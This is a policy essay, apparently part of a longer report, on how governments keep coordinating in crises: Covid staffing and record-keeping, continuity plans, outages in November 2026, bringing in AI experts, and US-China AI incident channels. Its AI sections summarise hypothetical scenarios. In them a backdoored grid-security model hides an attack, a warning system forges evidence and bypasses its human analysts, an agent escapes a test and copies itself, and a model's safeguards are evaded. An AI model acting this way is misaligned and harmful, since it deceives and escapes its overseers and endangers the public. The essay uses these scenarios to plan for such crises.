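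The outbreak around Trump also threatened the people who might have had to stand in for him. Several guests at a White House ceremony on 26 September later tested positive, including two senators. Vice President Mike Pence also attended but was not infected. On 6 October most of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, went into quarantine because an admiral they had met at the Pentagon had the virus.

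### Messages, records and tired staff

Remote working kept governments running in 2020, but it made them less secure. When the British Cabinet met entirely by video on 31 March, Johnson posted a picture of the screen that showed the Zoom meeting number.

Ministers and advisers also made many decisions on WhatsApp, which was fast and let people take part while they isolated. But when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the messages, technicians could not recover Johnson's from late January to early June 2020, a period that includes the decision to lock down. They were on an old phone that he had stopped using in 2021, after it emerged that his number had been on the internet for years. Under Cabinet Office guidance from 2023, ministers and officials may still use such apps but should copy significant exchanges into government records. They are likely to forget this in an emergency unless someone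 is given the job of copying.

Staff who stay healthy also have to cover for those who don't. If four of ten staff are absent and the workload stays the same, each of the other six has 67% more to do. In a 2021 survey for CDC, the American public health agency, Bryant-Genevier and colleagues found that 53% of about 26,000 state and local public health workers had recent symptoms of at least one mental health condition. Symptoms were more common among those who could not take time off. The sample was not random, so the 53% may be too high, but the link with time off is plausible.

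Tiredness also impairs judgement well before people collapse. In 1997 Dawson and Reid found that people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination test as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in much of Europe. Deciding whether to close schools is a different task, but exhaustion probably impairs it too.

### How much spare people help

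Suppose a coordinating body works properly only when ten particular people are all present, and each has an independent 20% chance of being absent on a given day. The body will then work properly on only about 11% of days (0.8¹⁰).

If three people can do a job and each has an independent 20% chance of being absent, the chance that all three are absent is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The table extends this to ten jobs, each with its own set of trained people.

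| Trained people per job | Chance that a given job is empty | Chance that at least one of ten jobs is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | 4% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8% |

American pandemic plans from 2006 assumed that up to 40% of staff might be absent at the peak. At that rate, even with three people per job, the chance that at least one of the ten jobs has nobody to do it rises to 48%.

These figures all assume that one person's absence does not make another's more likely, which is false for people who share a room. Say that each person still has a 20% chance of being absent, but 5 percentage points of this come from an event that removes everyone in the room at once, such as an infectious colleague. The remaining risk, *p*, then follows from 0.05 + 0.95*p* = 0.20, so *p* is about 0.158. The chance that all three people are absent becomes

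0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%

This is nearly seven times the original 0.8%. Training a fourth person in the same room lowers the probability only to 5.1%, and adding more deputies there can't bring it below 5%. Moving one of the original three to another building helps more than adding deputies in the same room, lowering the probability to 1.5%.

A shared network or supplier has the same effect. If three deputies in three cities can be reached only through one email service, nobody can contact any of them when it fails.

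### What continuity plans require

Most official continuity plans have similar elements. The American details below come mainly from Federal Continuity Directive 1, which FEMA issued in 2017 for federal agencies. President Trump ordered a review of national continuity policy in March 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

- Lines of succession: a written order of who takes over each key post. FEMA advises having at least three successors where possible, some of them in a different region.
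- Delegated authority: a document that says which powers pass to a successor, when, and with what limits. Raab had the post of deputy without a clear, published delegation.
- Alternative sites: agencies must be able to resume their essential work within 12 hours and keep it going for up to 30 days. Staff can do some of this work from home.
- Backup communications: these include a service that gives officials' calls priority on a crowded telephone network. It helps when too many people are calling, but not when the network itself is down.
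- Rotation of staff: under incident command, work often runs in 12-hour periods, with a briefing at each handover. In an epidemic, the shifts should also avoid meeting in person, or one infection can remove both.
- Devolution: handing the whole job to another office if the first one can no longer do it.

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act requires emergency services, councils and many health bodies to plan how they would keep working in an emergency. The duty falls mainly on local bodies like these, although when illness disrupted government in March 2020, it did the most harm in Downing Street.

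A plan can meet every item on this list and still depend on one supplier. Agencies can find these weak points by tracing each backup to the company, cable or login system it relies on.

### Two outages in November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, began to fail on 12 November 2026. According to Newsbricks' *Microsoft Reveals Reason Behind Global Outlook & Teams Outage*, a network change interacted with an earlier upgrade and disrupted the component that checks whether servers are healthy. Groups of servers dropped out, and their traffic overloaded the remaining servers. Some of the servers Microsoft restored stopped responding again as soon as traffic returned. Microsoft had plenty of spare machines, but they all depended on the same kind of health check.

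Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 24 hours and that Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that online meetings in Teams largely worked, but calendars and scheduling did not. An official could therefore join an emergency meeting only if someone had found another way to announce it. The article also reports disruption to Microsoft's Defender security software and to the links between Microsoft 365 and the AI tools of OpenAI and Anthropic.

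IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat as Microsoft Teams Falters* reports that some users couldn't open Microsoft's own status page and that the State of Michigan warned its email replies might be late. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad claims that hospitals and police stations in Britain and Australia went back to paper and telephones, but it doesn't name any of them.

The following afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for almost five hours. It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover from nationwide* (2026). The FAA said in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) that two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, flooded its network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five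 seconds. This disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. L3Harris, which runs the network, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites.

Seventeen of the 22 centres failed together because they shared a network. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of exactly 17 failing on the same day would be less than one in 10²⁹. The FAA has since switched off the function involved on about 60 similar routers, which should protect it better than adding a 23rd centre would.

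The fallback worked, but it disrupted air travel. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed up, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though some for other reasons.

The FAA had found no sign of an attack and was still investigating the root cause when it issued its statement. It also said the failure was unrelated to SMART, its new AI-enhanced data system. SMART's maker had already denied any link (Rose, Kim and Chappell, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*, 2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the Microsoft outage was unconnected too (The Watchers, *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage*, 2026).

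The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, at first wrongly said on X that the fault affected all the centres. The FAA and Microsoft also posted updates there. A social network is a reasonable way to reach the public when email fails, but it is another private service that officials do not control.

An official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that his team's count of outages for the week of the two failures was only slightly higher than in the previous 52 weeks (MeriTalk, 2026). But a simple count doesn't measure how dangerous outages are, because a failed company website counts the same as a failed air traffic network.

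### When officials cannot trust their own systems

An AI event may leave the coordinating body's systems running but untrustworthy. This is harder to deal with than an ordinary outage, which is easy to notice, because people go on using the systems.

Impersonation is already common enough to plan for, and seeing a colleague's face on a screen no longer proves who is speaking. In 2025 someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, messaged and called senators, governors and business leaders, some of whom heard a voice that sounded like hers. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which they had faked every other participant.

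Attackers may also read the messages of the people trying to stop them. The hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds breach, which spread through a widely used network management program, gained access to the email of the acting homeland security secretary and some of his department's cybersecurity staff.

The software and the evidence can also fail together. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, describes seven possible AI crises, including two in which officials cannot rely on what a system reports. In one, a group of electricity grid operators uses an AI model to detect cyber attacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate, but the model keeps reporting that nothing is wrong, and investigators suspect that a foreign state has planted a hidden trigger in it. In the other, a military warning system raises the alert level and presents forged satellite data and fake recordings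 of enemy leaders as evidence. It also bypasses the human analysts who are supposed to check its findings.

Both cases make the developer hard to replace. It knows the model best and may hold the only complete records, but it also has a stake in the investigation's outcome. A response team that uses the same developer's model to search those records or summarise reports would be investigating a fault with a tool that shares it. An agency can reduce this dependence by keeping its own copies of the records from important systems and examining them with another supplier's tools.

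A backup communication channel needs its own devices, supplier and login system, because a second app on a compromised laptop shares the laptop's weaknesses. CISA's ransomware guide advises victims to use phone calls or similar means, so that intruders don't learn they have been detected. But phone networks can also be compromised. In 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into several phone companies, CISA told senior American officials to use encrypted messaging. Each channel protects against only some attacks, so a coordinating body needs at least two backups.

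Encryption does not prevent users from adding the wrong person to a conversation. In March 2025 Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials discussed air strikes in Yemen. Some of the messages were set to disappear, which repeated the record-keeping problem of 2020.

Simple identity checks work against most of this. An official who receives an urgent order can ring back on a number from a printed list, or ask for a code word agreed in person. If the order is hard to reverse, such as disconnecting a data centre, a second person should confirm it through another channel. Warnings need lighter checks, since a real report from a stranger may be the first sign of trouble. Staff can investigate an unverified warning at once, as long as they verify any order that follows from it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra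 and Murphy, 2026) discusses the line that US officials plan for reporting AI incidents to China. That line would need similar checks.

Offline procedures cover the hours when no communication channel works. They include printed contact lists, a paper log of decisions and standing instructions for people who cannot reach the centre. For example, an instruction might allow a grid operator to switch off a suspect AI system after 30 minutes without an answer. But in the grid scenario, operators would then return to older, separate systems and lose the ability to detect threats jointly during a possible attack. An operator can make that choice sensibly only if it has already run the grid on the older systems and knows what it would lose.

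### Bringing in AI experts at short notice

Surge capacity means extra trained people and resources that can arrive within days. Governments need it for AI because few of the relevant experts work for them. One person interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the leading US government group for assessing AI, but it had just over 20 staff when they wrote. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI corps in 2024, but a number of them soon left.

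O’Brien and colleagues, who come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge ERA, wanted to know how fast the government could bring in others. Besides the grid and the warning system, their scenarios are:

- A company's model works out secret details of American satellite coverage from public information.
- An AI agent built for spying escapes from a test and copies itself across networks.
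- Hackers steal and publish a model with strong skills in biological design.
- Someone gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to create and release a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

The seven scenarios were chosen partly because outside AI experts could make a difference in them, so they can't be used to estimate how many AI crises would need such experts. They are more useful for showing the range of skills required. All seven need people who can test a model's behaviour, and several also need specialists in tracing corrupted data or in how AI agents interact.

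The table gives the main delays, as the Institute for Law & AI version of the study describes them. Many of the times are estimates from officials and other practitioners.

| Step | Usual time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from a university or non-profit | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies; the lender can end the loan at any time |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Can be quick, but internal reviews may slow it | The person may not do the work of regular staff |
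| Special appointment under "Schedule A" | Weeks or months | The government pays the whole salary, at federal rates |
| Order under an existing contract | Weeks, or up to two months | A new contract usually takes several months or more |
| Secret clearance | Several months | US citizens only |
| Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence | At least 6 months, often a year or more | US citizens only |

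Getting a building pass, a computer and access to files normally takes a few more weeks. An expert who applies for clearance on the first day of a crisis could easily still be waiting for it when the crisis ends. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

Other rules put people off or exclude them. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens, which can exclude them. Researchers at AI companies often own shares, which can create a conflict of interest, and few would sell them for two weeks of government work. Agencies also differ in how they treat past drug use.

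O’Brien and colleagues make six main proposals:

1. Agencies list the AI experts they already have, including their clearances.
2. The government creates a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts who already have clearance.
3. Agencies add crisis clauses to contracts and keep some experts on retainer.
4. Congress or the federal personnel office creates a new way to hire AI experts from companies.
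5. Agencies speed up clearances and apply more consistent standards.
6. Agencies train or recruit hiring staff who understand AI.

According to the study, the reserve corps is the only proposal that might be enough on its own. Reservists would keep their normal jobs, serve for up to 130 days a year and train together, perhaps twice a year. The slowest steps would then happen before the crisis. The study compares four possible homes for the corps: the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency powers, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it.

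Some of this could happen without a new law. The personnel office can create a Schedule A category for AI emergencies on its own, which would take months rather than years, according to the study. The office's director, Scott Kupor, is well placed to do it because he also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

A reserve may have fewer people available in a crisis than are on its list. Employers are most likely to hold on to their experts during an AI crisis, when they need them too, and an attack on several developers may make many reservists unavailable on the same day. Reservists from the developer whose model has failed may know it best, but their employer stands to gain from shaping the official response. The study suggests restricting what these reservists can see and decide. Having reservists from at least two employers for each skill, including one that does not develop frontier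 models, would also help.

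## Coordinating between countries

No authority can overrule countries the way a national government can overrule a region that hoards masks, so a joint response depends on each government expecting to gain from it. In 2020 nearly all of them stood to gain, because an epidemic that spreads widely abroad tends to come back, yet within weeks many had stopped exporting medical goods.

### Export bans

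Germany banned most exports of masks, gloves and protective suits on 4 March 2020, a day after France requisitioned its masks. Italy, then the worst-hit country in Europe, had asked its EU partners for equipment in late February and at first received none. German customs officers held up a lorry carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland. By late April the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies, because of the pandemic.

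Each ban made sense to the government that imposed it. Factories could not make enough masks for everyone, and a minister who let them leave while local nurses went without would have had to answer for it at home. The foreigners who lost out had no vote. Governments also had to guess what their neighbours would do, and that guess can settle the matter by itself. Suppose two countries make different medical goods, and each scores the possible outcomes for itself like this:

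| | The other country exports | The other country bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| We export | 4 | 0 |
| We ban exports | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both export. But if *p* is the probability that the other country will export, exporting is worth 4*p* and a ban is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so exporting is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is only 60% sure of its neighbour exporting will impose a ban, and a neighbour with the same doubt will do the same. Reassurance can fix this, but not when the temptation to ban is greater. If a ban scored 5 while the other country exported, banning would be the better choice whatever the other country did, and only a penalty or a payment would change that.

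Events in Europe suggest that countries restricted exports in large part because they doubted they could get supplies from one another. On 15 March the European Commission introduced a licence requirement for protective equipment leaving the EU, and Germany and France then eased their restrictions on sending it to other members. The supply of masks had barely grown since the week before, but each member could now expect the others' equipment to remain available to it. The Commission had also pressed both governments to ease their restrictions, which may also explain the change. The licence requirement made it harder for countries just outside the EU to get equipment. Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, called European solidarity a fairy tale and turned to China for help.

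### A hundred days for one resolution

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. The Security Council did not back him until 1 July, when it passed resolution 2532. In those 100 days recorded COVID-19 deaths rose from roughly 15,000 to more than 500,000.

The members mostly agreed about the ceasefire but were stuck on whether to mention WHO, which the United States had accused of covering up for China. China wanted the resolution to support WHO, but American diplomats would not accept even an indirect reference, and the final text does not mention WHO.

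In September 2014 the Council had declared Ebola a threat to international peace, in a resolution co-sponsored by more than 130 countries. No great power was being accused of causing that epidemic. The later delay over the ceasefire call may have led to few deaths, because the Council does not run health programmes and few armed groups obeyed the call once it had passed. It is better evidence of how little the United States and China could agree on once they had begun to blame each other.

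### COVAX

COVAX was an attempt to share vaccines fairly by buying them together before anyone knew which would work. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran it with WHO and CEPI, a fund for vaccine research. UNICEF handled most deliveries. Under the plan, richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer members. COVAX would pool the money and sign contracts with several manufacturers. It would send doses to every member in proportion to population until each could vaccinate 20% of its people, then give priority to the countries most at risk.

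The pool was a form of insurance. If each experimental vaccine has an independent 20% chance of succeeding, a country with one contract has a 20% chance of getting a vaccine, while a pool with ten contracts has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Pooling is therefore very attractive to a small country, but a rich one can sign several contracts by itself and keep all the doses. By mid-November 2020, countries with about 14% of the world's population had reserved just over half of some 7.5 billion doses.

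COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million. Its first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, having delivered nearly two billion doses in all.

People who have studied the shortfall disagree about the main cause:

- Rich countries had bought up the early supply, and manufacturers served them first.
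- Donors paid late. COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer members by the end of 2020, when the best places in the queue had gone.
- India stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021, as its own epidemic exploded. COVAX had counted on one Indian company, the Serum Institute, for most of its doses in the first half of the year.
- Too few companies were allowed to make the vaccines. Campaigners blamed patents and the developers' refusal to share know-how.
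- Poor countries could not use the doses in time. In December 2021 alone they turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because these were about to expire.

The timing of the deliveries helps to distinguish between these explanations. COVAX had shipped only about 300 million doses by the end of September 2021, so roughly two-thirds of the year's total came in the last three months. There were hardly any doses to send in the spring, whereas they would have piled up then if weak health systems had been the main obstacle. Refrigerators and staff became the bottleneck only once supply had recovered. India's ban explains much of the gap from April to October, though COVAX had chosen to rely heavily on India's Serum Institute, partly because richer buyers had taken so much of the output elsewhere. The patent argument is harder to judge. A waiver in 2020 would probably have produced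 few extra doses in 2021, since new factories take many months to start up, but earlier agreements to share know-how might have produced more.

The payoff table also applies to COVAX, the pooled vaccine-buying scheme. COVAX let its members make separate deals with the same manufacturers, so a rich country could join the pool and still compete with it for doses.

### The EU's joint purchase

The EU closed that gap by buying vaccines jointly. In June 2020 Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had started buying vaccines as a group, which alarmed smaller members. The Commission then took over the negotiations for all 27 countries, with €2.7 billion for down payments. Members promised not to bargain separately with the same companies. Each country could buy doses in proportion to its population at a common price, so small members such as Malta did not have to outbid large ones such as Germany.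 Vaccination began across the EU within a few days at the end of December 2020, and by the end of August 2021 about 70% of adults had received a full course.

The EU's joint vaccine purchasing was slow. The EU reached its agreement with Pfizer and BioNTech in November 2020, about four months after the United States and Britain. AstraZeneca then delivered around 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, far fewer than the EU had expected. By the end of March the EU had given about 16 doses per 100 people and Britain about 52. The EU's auditors later criticised the late start. They also complained that the Commission would not give them records of the preliminary talks on its largest contract, which was for up to 1.8 billion Pfizer doses. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had been personally involved in those talks. In 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had not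 properly justified its refusal to release her text messages with Pfizer's chief executive.

The joint purchase also did nothing for countries outside the EU. When deliveries fell short, the EU began requiring licences for vaccine exports, and in March 2021 Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU had money, factories, a common legal system and a body that could sign contracts for all its members, and COVAX had none of these to the same degree. The EU's success shows that states can stop bidding against one another, but it is weak evidence that the whole world can do so, because EU members benefited partly from a stronger position against everyone else.

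### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

A country that quickly reports and shares a virus helps everyone but may get nothing back. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians would be unable to afford. States have tried to give countries that share viruses a better bargain through the central exchange in the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted in May 2025.

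Under the agreement, states would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating companies would set aside 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic emergency for WHO to distribute, with at least half of it donated. The Assembly left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, which negotiators were to present in May 2026. Countries with large drug industries want scientists to have open access to the sequences. Many African and Asian governments want anyone who uses them to sign a contract first, because a promise to share vaccines is hard to enforce once the sequence is public.

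No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 states must then ratify it before it comes into force. WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and still took 21 months to come into force after its adoption. The agreement was therefore not in force when Ebola broke out in the DRC in May 2026. Its 20% rule would not have applied anyway, because WHO did not class that epidemic as a pandemic emergency.

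The United States will not be part of this bargain. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In his order, he cited WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states and what he called unfairly large American payments compared with China's. The complaint about independence has some basis, since WHO praised China's openness in January 2020 while Chinese officials were withholding information. The complaint about money is weaker because, although the United States paid about eight times as much as China in 2022–23, most of that was voluntary, so it could have paid less and stayed. The United States had also rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025.

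Most countries still exchange outbreak data through WHO. The United States has instead been making separate agreements, mostly with African governments, and had more than a dozen by early 2026. These agreements typically combine health funding with requirements to share data. A Kenyan court suspended the data-sharing part of Kenya's agreement in December 2025. Zimbabwe broke off talks two months later, raising the same objection as Indonesia, because it would have had to hand over samples without any guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines. California has joined WHO's outbreak response network on its own, and scientists everywhere can still use shared databases of virus sequences.

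The International Health Regulations have 196 parties. Linking every pair would take 19,110 agreements (196 × 195 ÷ 2), while a central body needs only one link to each party. The United States would need just 195 agreements to reach all the others, and it has the money and embassies to build many of them. But an outbreak may well begin in a country with which it has no agreement, and other countries lose the early findings of American laboratories unless the United States chooses to send them.

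### The US-China channel for AI incidents

AI does not yet have a central body for governments to join or leave. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks, and at their Washington summit in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

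The United States and China announced their incident channel in different words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two versions side by side. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's term. The Chinese version uses "AI" instead but is otherwise the same. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that a Chinese spokesperson expressed only respect for the American wording. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but neither announcement defines an incident.

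Before the September summit, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48. In a speech on 10 November, he spoke of a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

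Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day the Brazilian magazine Veja, in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, still expected officials to settle the details of the channel in the coming days. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be a good thing but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Bessent described the results on television the next day, and his account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers military AI, chips and trade but not the incident channel. The public record is therefore evidence only of an agreement to create a channel. Officials may have opened a line without announcing it, but it is of limited use if the people who would have to send warnings up to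 it don't know about it.

The result Bessent stressed most was that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, but it appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned only keeping AI under human control in general. Leaders can reaffirm a principle without a written text, but an incident channel needs one so that a duty officer knows whether a particular event calls for using it.

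### Who would answer

The Super Intelligence Force, the Treasury or CISA could reasonably handle the American end. The Treasury has led the talks, and CISA knows most about cyber attacks. China's national emergency plan gives some idea of how the Chinese side is organized. The version revised in February 2025 includes AI security among the risks the government must prepare for, along with familiar ones such as natural disasters and epidemics. The plan is a general framework under which ministries and provinces write more specific plans, and the central leadership directs the response to the most serious events.

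Including AI in the plan gives Chinese officials a recognised reason to report an AI accident to their superiors. But a domestic plan does not specify whom an American official should call. It may also slow the reply if a Chinese duty officer has to wait for instructions from senior leaders before speaking to a foreigner.

Distrust could keep even a well-designed channel from being used. According to Al Bayan, Trump told reporters after the September summit that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, supports crisis channels but warns against letting them drift towards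 enforceable limits that rivals could exploit. A line for reporting accidents imposes no such limits, which is probably why neither government has dropped the idea.

### Earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after ordinary diplomatic messages had proved too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger and could only hope that he went straight to the office. The new line used teleprinters, which gave each side a written text to translate and think over.

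The most relevant use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, the United States sent aircraft from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders might have taken them for an American entry into the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the planes were going to the ship. The Soviets could check this for themselves because the planes flew where he said they would.

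China and the United States agreed in 2008 to set up a hotline between their defence ministries. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times the American side had used it, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

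| Channel | Who answers | Routine use | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Staff on duty at all hours | Test messages every hour | Leaders exchanged messages in the 1967 war |
| India-Pakistan military line | The two heads of military operations | Usually weekly calls | Used to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025 |
| US-China defence link, 2008 | Defence ministries; both sides arrange calls in advance | Occasional | China refused a call in February 2023 |
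| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Not announced | None known | Untested |

India and Pakistan trust each other no more than the United States and China do, but their hotline has a named officer at each end who is used to talking to the other. Hostility alone therefore does not explain why American calls to China go unanswered. Chinese officials also object to the purpose of military hotlines, which they have compared to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. In their view, the safest course would be for American ships and aircraft to stay away from China's coast. This objection is weaker when the emergency involves an AI agent that neither government sent. Chinese generals have also taken some American calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, the top American officer, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack.

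Regular meetings might help to keep communication open. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea, and argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The cyber crime talks and hotline that the two countries agreed on in 2015 also lapsed within a few years, and an AI dialogue could too. Technical staff at the agencies that already handle cyber attacks could keep a second link. Governments might cut that as well, but it would attract less attention. At the September summit, the two countries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication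 between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which would matter if soldiers noticed an AI incident first.

### Showing that an intrusion was an accident

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. China sees a skilled intrusion coming from American servers. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could then assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

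A denial is worth almost nothing, because a guilty government would issue the same one. Evidence helps only to the extent that an innocent party is more likely to produce it than a guilty one. In terms of odds:

new odds that it was deliberate = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if deliberate ÷ chance of seeing it if accidental)

If China initially thinks a deliberate attack is as likely as not, the odds of one are 1. A bare denial would come whether or not the attack was deliberate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The American caller could instead hand over a full list of the agent's accounts and targets, including break-ins that China had not yet found. An honest government might do this 80% of the time and an attacker 10% of the time, because sharing the list would ruin the attacker's operation. The odds would then fall to 1/8, a probability of about 11%.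 If China had started out 90% sure of an attack, the same list would lower the probability only to 53%, and China would need more evidence, of a different kind.

The following steps would each be awkward for a real attacker:

1. Call before the victim has noticed anything.
2. Give the network addresses, accounts and stolen passwords that the agent used, so that the victim can check them against its own records and lock the agent out.
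3. Name a time at which the agent will stop, and stop it then.
4. Send a digital fingerprint of the agent's full records at once. This is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The sender can keep the records private for now, and the victim can later confirm that nobody edited them after the call.
5. Let specialists whom both sides accept examine the records and confirm the deletion of any copied data.

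None of this is proof, because a fingerprint shows only that the records have not changed since the call, not that they were accurate then. An attacker could also stop on time. The records would reveal how an advanced model works and perhaps which security flaws it can identify, so the developer and its government would resist showing them. The victim would also be reluctant to reveal how much it had detected. Both sides would find it easier to agree in advance on a minimum set of facts to exchange.

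The government also has to get the records from the developer before it can share them. This is harder with publicly released models because anyone can run them. If criminals in a third country attack an American hospital with a Chinese model, the Chinese government may have no records to share. In November, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used for cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne. An angry public might not distinguish between the model's developer and the person who ran it.

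If countries had a trusted way to tell each other that an incident was an accident, a state could also use it to disguise a deliberate attack. Space law suggests one remedy, since a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it does on the ground, whatever the cause. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the two countries settled for C$3 million without having to establish fault. A similar rule for AI agents would give states less to gain from lying about intent.

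### Whether a crisis can make cooperation possible

If governments cannot agree now, a disaster may bring them round. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, make this argument. They do not wish for a crisis, but they think binding rules on AI may become possible only when inaction costs too much to ignore. They compare three past crises and draw out four factors that decide whether one leads to lasting rules:

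- Framing: people see the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure.
- Authority: someone can decide quickly, and others accept that person's right to do so.
- Pathways: laws, forums or procedures already exist to turn decisions into action.
- Incentives: the main parties gain enough from the new rules to keep them.

Countries coordinated successfully in response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and used emergency powers, experts understood how the losses were spreading, and the G20 group of large economies gave leaders a place to meet. The Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks followed. But countries with little influence had to accept rules that others wrote.

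The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost England's health service £92 million. Companies worked informally with Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, and a lone researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain reformed its own cyber response afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution was responsible for making changes. COVID-19 is the example of failed coordination. Governments disputed the virus's origin, politicised the experts and blamed each other, and Wilkinson and colleagues see few lasting international arrangements as a result.

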